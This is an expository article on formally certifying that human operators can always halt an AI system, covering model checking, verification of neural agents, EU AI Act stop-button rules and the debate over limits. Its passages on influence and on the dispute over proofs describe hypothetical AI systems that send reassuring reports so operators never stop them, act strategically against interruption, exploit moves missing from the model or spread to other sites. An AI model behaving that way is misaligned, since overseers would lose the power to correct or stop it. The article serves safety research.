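Gleizer and colleagues acknowledge that a controller built from the reduced model has fewer moves to choose from. This does no harm when the aim is to find one working controller, but it can produce a false certificate for the halt claim. For example, suppose design A has an extra move, *inspect*, which blocks a cut and keeps the machine running. Waiting leads to run or cut, while inspecting leads only to run, so the algorithm deletes *wait*. The state cut is then unreachable, so the algorithm deletes it too. The halt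 claim is therefore true in the reduced model but false in the original.

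## Applying the proof to a real AI system

A model checker proves that the halt claim, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, holds in a model. To assert the claim about a real machine, an engineer also needs evidence that the model fits the machine. A certificate combines the proof with that evidence.

### The contents of a certificate

A certificate for the halt claim has five parts, in this order:

1. a model that lists the players, their moves, the result of every combination of moves and the starting state;
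2. the formula, with a statement of what "halted" means for the physical system;
3. the proof on the abstract model;
4. evidence of a combined relation between that model and the real system, so that every operator move in the model has a real counterpart and every real step has a counterpart in the model;
5. a list of assumptions.

An error in any part can make the certificate too strong, so that it includes a power the operator does not have. Other errors only make the result inconclusive, because the check fails even though the design is sound. Someone will investigate an inconclusive result at once because there is no proof, but a certificate that is too strong can go unnoticed because it looks just like a correct one.

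| Part | Error that makes it too strong | Error that makes it inconclusive | How the dangerous error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | a system move is missing, or the operator has a move that does not exist | the system has a move that does not exist | the logs contain a step that the model cannot reproduce |
| Formula | it is weaker than the requirement | it is stricter than the requirement | it is true of a small design known to be bad |
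| Proof | a bug makes the checker accept a false claim | the checker runs out of time or memory | an independent program rejects the proof |
| Relation | someone tested the wrong direction or matched only some of the real steps | the abstract model is too coarse | an operator move lacks the effect that the model guarantees |
| Assumptions | one of them is false | the engineer omitted a true one that the proof needs | a drill or a measurement contradicts it |

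A missing operator move can make the certificate inconclusive or, as the abstract model without *wait* showed, too strong.

#### A missing system move

If the model leaves out a move that the real system can make, the proof doesn't show that the operator can always halt the real system. The operator's strategy has to succeed against every reply, but the checker tries only the replies in the model. Suppose a real machine follows design C, the fail-safe version of the stop-button game, but its software can also enter a maintenance mode in which the button doesn't work. If the modeller didn't know about this mode, the check still succeeds, even though the operator can't always halt the machine.

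The omission would be harmless if the model already allowed every result of the missing move as a reply to the same operator move, because the relation would still hold. But nobody can check this for a move they don't know about. One logged step outside the model is enough to prove the model wrong, but even a year of logs without one doesn't rule out such a step later.

The modeller should therefore describe what the system could do, not what anyone expects it to do. If three wires lead from the computer to the machine, the model can let the system put any signal on any wire at any time. By contrast, the model should include an operator's move only after that move has passed a test on the real equipment.

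#### Checking the other parts

Small test models can catch a wrong formula. The halt claim should be false in the run state of designs A and B and true in that of design C. An engineer who mistakenly wrote AG EF halted would notice the error because that formula is true in design B. The certificate also has to define "halted", for example by specifying whether an AI system that runs in several data centres must stop in all of them.

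The proof should be in a form that a second program can check without trusting the first. For the halt claim, it can be a set of states with a number for each state and an operator move for each state that isn't numbered 0. The second program confirms that:

- the set contains the starting state, and no combination of moves leads out of it;
- every state numbered 0 is halted;
- from every other state, the listed move leads only to states with lower numbers, whatever the system does.

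For design C, the set is {run, halted}, and run has the number 1 and the move *press*. The largest number assigned to a state in the set is also a deadline, in steps, for the halt.

The evidence for the relation has two links. The first connects the abstract model to a detailed one. A program can test this link, or the engineer can build the abstract model by a method that guarantees it. The second connects the detailed model to the machine, and its evidence has to come from circuit diagrams, source code, inspections and drills. During operation, a monitor can follow the abstract state and raise an alarm when the machine takes a step the model does not allow. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* similarly checks messages between agents. The monitor's alarm comes after the unexpected step, when the operator may already have lost the power to halt the machine.

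The list of assumptions includes what the operator can see, how often the relay fails, how long a step lasts and whether the scheduler is fair. It should also name the version of the system that the certificate covers, because an update that adds a tool may give the AI system new moves.

### Systems with learned components

Proving the halt claim often does not require analysing the neural network. If the AI system is the operator's opponent, the claim already covers everything the system might do, so the modeller can replace the network with a player who may choose any output. The proof still holds after retraining, as long as the possible outputs and their effects stay the same.

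The proof can depend on the network's behaviour, for example when a learned monitor has to recognize danger and press the button for the operator, or when a design is safe only under certain policies, as design B is.

#### Bounded ATL for aircraft

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for checking ability claims about systems with neural components. Each agent perceives its surroundings through neural networks and chooses its actions by ordinary programmed rules. The states contain real numbers, such as altitude and speed, so there can be infinitely many states, and a checker cannot list them all.

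The method instead translates the claim into a *mixed integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit in the networks computes max(0, *x*), which is linear on each side of zero, so a variable that must be 0 or 1 can indicate which side applies. Other 0-or-1 variables represent the coalition's possible moves, and exactly one of them must equal 1. The constraints for all the opponents' replies must then hold together. To test a claim, a solver looks for a starting state in which the claim is false. If there is none, the claim holds for every starting state.

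The basic claim in Akintunde and colleagues' language, ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩Xᵏ φ, means that *A* can bring about φ at the *k*th step. They limited the number of steps because the unlimited problem is undecidable. The language therefore can't express the halt claim, but it can express a limited version, in which the operator can force a halt within *k* more steps after any number of steps up to *n*. They proved that checking claims in this language is PSPACE-hard and belongs to coNEXPTIME, the class of problems where a program can check a proposed counterexample in exponential time. They left the exact complexity open.

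The test case has two aircraft on a possible collision course. Every second, each aircraft's warning system advises its pilot to climb, descend or hold, and the pilot then chooses between two accelerations. Each warning system consists of nine networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given previously, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. The claim is that one pilot can ensure a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after *k* seconds, whatever the other pilot does. The table shows how many seconds the check took when the method encoded the whole problem as a single program. The columns give the other aircraft's approximate starting height relative to the pilot's own.

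| Steps | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 9.63 | 9.22 |

A second version splits the problem into many small programs that can run in parallel. It was faster in some cases but never finished four steps within the hour. The method also doesn't require uniform strategies, so a claim may be true only because the pilot's choices depend on information the pilot lacks.

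#### Later work

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) studies games involving chance in which two agents move simultaneously. Each agent still keeps neural perception separate from programmed decisions.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) allow the whole agent to be a neural network with a memory of what it has observed. They check LTL claims, which concern every run under the given networks and do not involve strategies. In principle, their method could therefore check that a press always stops a particular trained system, but not that the operator has a winning strategy. Claims about a limited number of steps are decidable. Claims with no step limit are undecidable in general, but the method can prove some of them by finding an *invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state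 and that no step leaves. The method was faster than earlier ones in every comparison, by up to a factor of ten.

A quick check can be inconclusive. In one of their examples, a small network with memory takes inputs between 0 and 1 and always outputs 0. The quick method carries only a lower and an upper limit from step to step, and its upper limit for the output grows from 1 to 2 to 3. It therefore cannot prove that the output is at most 2 at the third step, although an exact method can.

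Verifying even a single neural network that isn't part of a game "remains an open problem", according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition's scoring penalizes a result that claims too much, but not one that is inconclusive. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

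Ladner and colleagues also describe a gap between the proofs and the networks that actually run. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and the output can depend on the software and the order of the calculations. These details may determine whether an input extremely close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample. The organizers therefore ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organizers let the tool that proposed the counterexample keep its points, but did not penalize another tool that had proved the property.

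A certificate for the relation must account for rounding. The engineer can treat the exact network as the abstract model and the running network as the concrete one, with a margin of error between them, as for other continuous systems. The results for the two aircraft also need a margin, because the solver accepts solutions that violate the constraints by up to a millionth.

### Having the power to halt and using it

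In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. In ATL terms, ⟨⟨rider⟩⟩X halted was true the whole time. Stopping an escalator without cause is also a mistake, because it can injure the people on it.

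An AI system may influence whether people use the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) study *corrigibility*, which requires an AI system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. They define a variant called *shutdown instructability* and prove that a system with this property shuts down appropriately, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user.

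Plain ATL leaves the influence out because ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted means only that a halting strategy exists. Its truth does not depend on which strategy the operator will choose, or why. Suppose two systems run on design C, and one reports its faults accurately while the other always sends reassuring reports. If the reports change neither the available moves nor their results, the two systems satisfy the same ATL formulas about halting. The second system's operator can press at any time but may never see a reason to. Requiring uniform strategies makes no difference, because an operator can press at once without knowing anything about the state.

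Obedience doesn't guarantee the power to halt either: in design B, a system may obey every press although the halt claim is false.

To prove something about use, an engineer has to put the operator's behaviour into the model. Suppose the operators' procedure is to press whenever an alarm sounds, and "danger" is true in the states where the machine ought to stop. We delete the operator moves that the procedure forbids and check

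⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(danger → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted).

This claim depends on the alarm sounding when it should and on people following the procedure. If the system can affect the alarm, the model has to include that as a system move. Persuasion is much harder to include, because the engineer would need a model of what people come to believe.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use (European Commission, *Article 14* page, text as of 27 July 2026). The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". To use this power well, they must also be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

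Article 14's requirement that oversight last as long as the system is in use resembles the outer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G of the halt claim. Halting in a "safe state" requires a stronger formula, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F(halted ∧ safe), which a design can fail to satisfy even if it satisfies the halt claim. If design C controls a vehicle and cutting the line stops the vehicle abruptly in traffic, the operator can still force a halt, but the system can prevent a safe one by cutting the line first. Article 14 doesn't set a deadline for the halt, require a formal proof, or specify whether the button has to work against a system that interferes with it.

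Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that AI agents do not necessarily count as high-risk, and they consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve and when operation may resume. He argues that stopping is an institutional practice with four dimensions: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. A proof of the halt claim covers what people can interrupt. The choice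 of coalition records who may interrupt it, but being able to press a button does not give a player the legal authority to do so.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and a proof about the button would not have supplied it. For physical harms and for AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system.

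OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a central system can halt the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if this system fails.

### The dispute over proofs about real AI systems

Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential in safety-critical applications, and Hosseini and colleagues say neural networks need them there. The argument is particularly strong for stop mechanisms because, as Perez warns, a sufficiently capable system could act strategically against interruption. Such a system might behave well in every test, but a proof also covers the moves it chose not to make during testing.

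The halt claim also requires less knowledge of the AI than most safety arguments. Engineers need to know which signals can leave the computer and how the equipment responds to them, but they don't have to predict what the system will want or do. They design that equipment, so they can inspect it and change it to fit the model. For example, they can add a relay that halts the machine whenever a line goes dead, so they don't have to foresee every way the line might fail.

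Sceptics object that the list of system moves is itself a claim about the world, and that no proof can show the list is complete. In an ordinary machine, a fault that the modeller overlooked happens by accident and may be rare, but a capable opponent may look for moves missing from the model. Omitting 1% of the system's moves can therefore reduce the protection by much more than 1%.

This objection is strongest for AI agents that act through networks, software tools and other people. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around a system at deployment and that its risks then stay relatively stable. They consider these assumptions fragile for autonomous agents, and a certificate for the halt claim relies on similar ones. Perez points out that many actors share control over such agents, and that a stop at one point may leave the activity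 running elsewhere. It may then be unclear which states count as "halted".

Supporters of proofs can reply that tests and audits also depend on assumptions about what the system can do, but these usually go unwritten. A certificate at least comes with a list of the system's assumed moves, which critics can challenge. The list must include every move the system can make, but it can also include moves the system can't make, because extra system moves can never produce a false certificate.

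For a system that runs at several sites, engineers can also prove the claim site by site. Suppose that each operator can force a halt at one site whatever everyone else does, and that a halted site stays halted. If every operator uses their halting strategy, all the sites will eventually be halted at the same time and stay halted. This would fit Perez's proposed duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at each site where someone can halt it.

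AI may also reduce the work. In Aruta and colleagues' method, a language model proposes strategies and a model checker accepts or rejects them. A program could propose abstract models and relations in the same way, and its mistakes would not weaken the proof as long as a reliable checker tested every proposal.

Sceptics answer that if the model allows the system too many actions, the claim may be impossible to prove. If the model lets the system start running at a new site at any time, the operators can never be sure of halting it everywhere. If the model rules this out, the proof applies to the real system only if that system cannot do it either. A better search for proofs does not help, because the checker tests proposals against the model, not the real system.

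The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether someone can limit and inspect the channels through which a particular system acts. For a factory robot whose motors share one power supply, an electrician can do much of this. For an agent with accounts on many outside services, probably no one could list every channel, and a proof about one data centre would not show what continues to run in the others.
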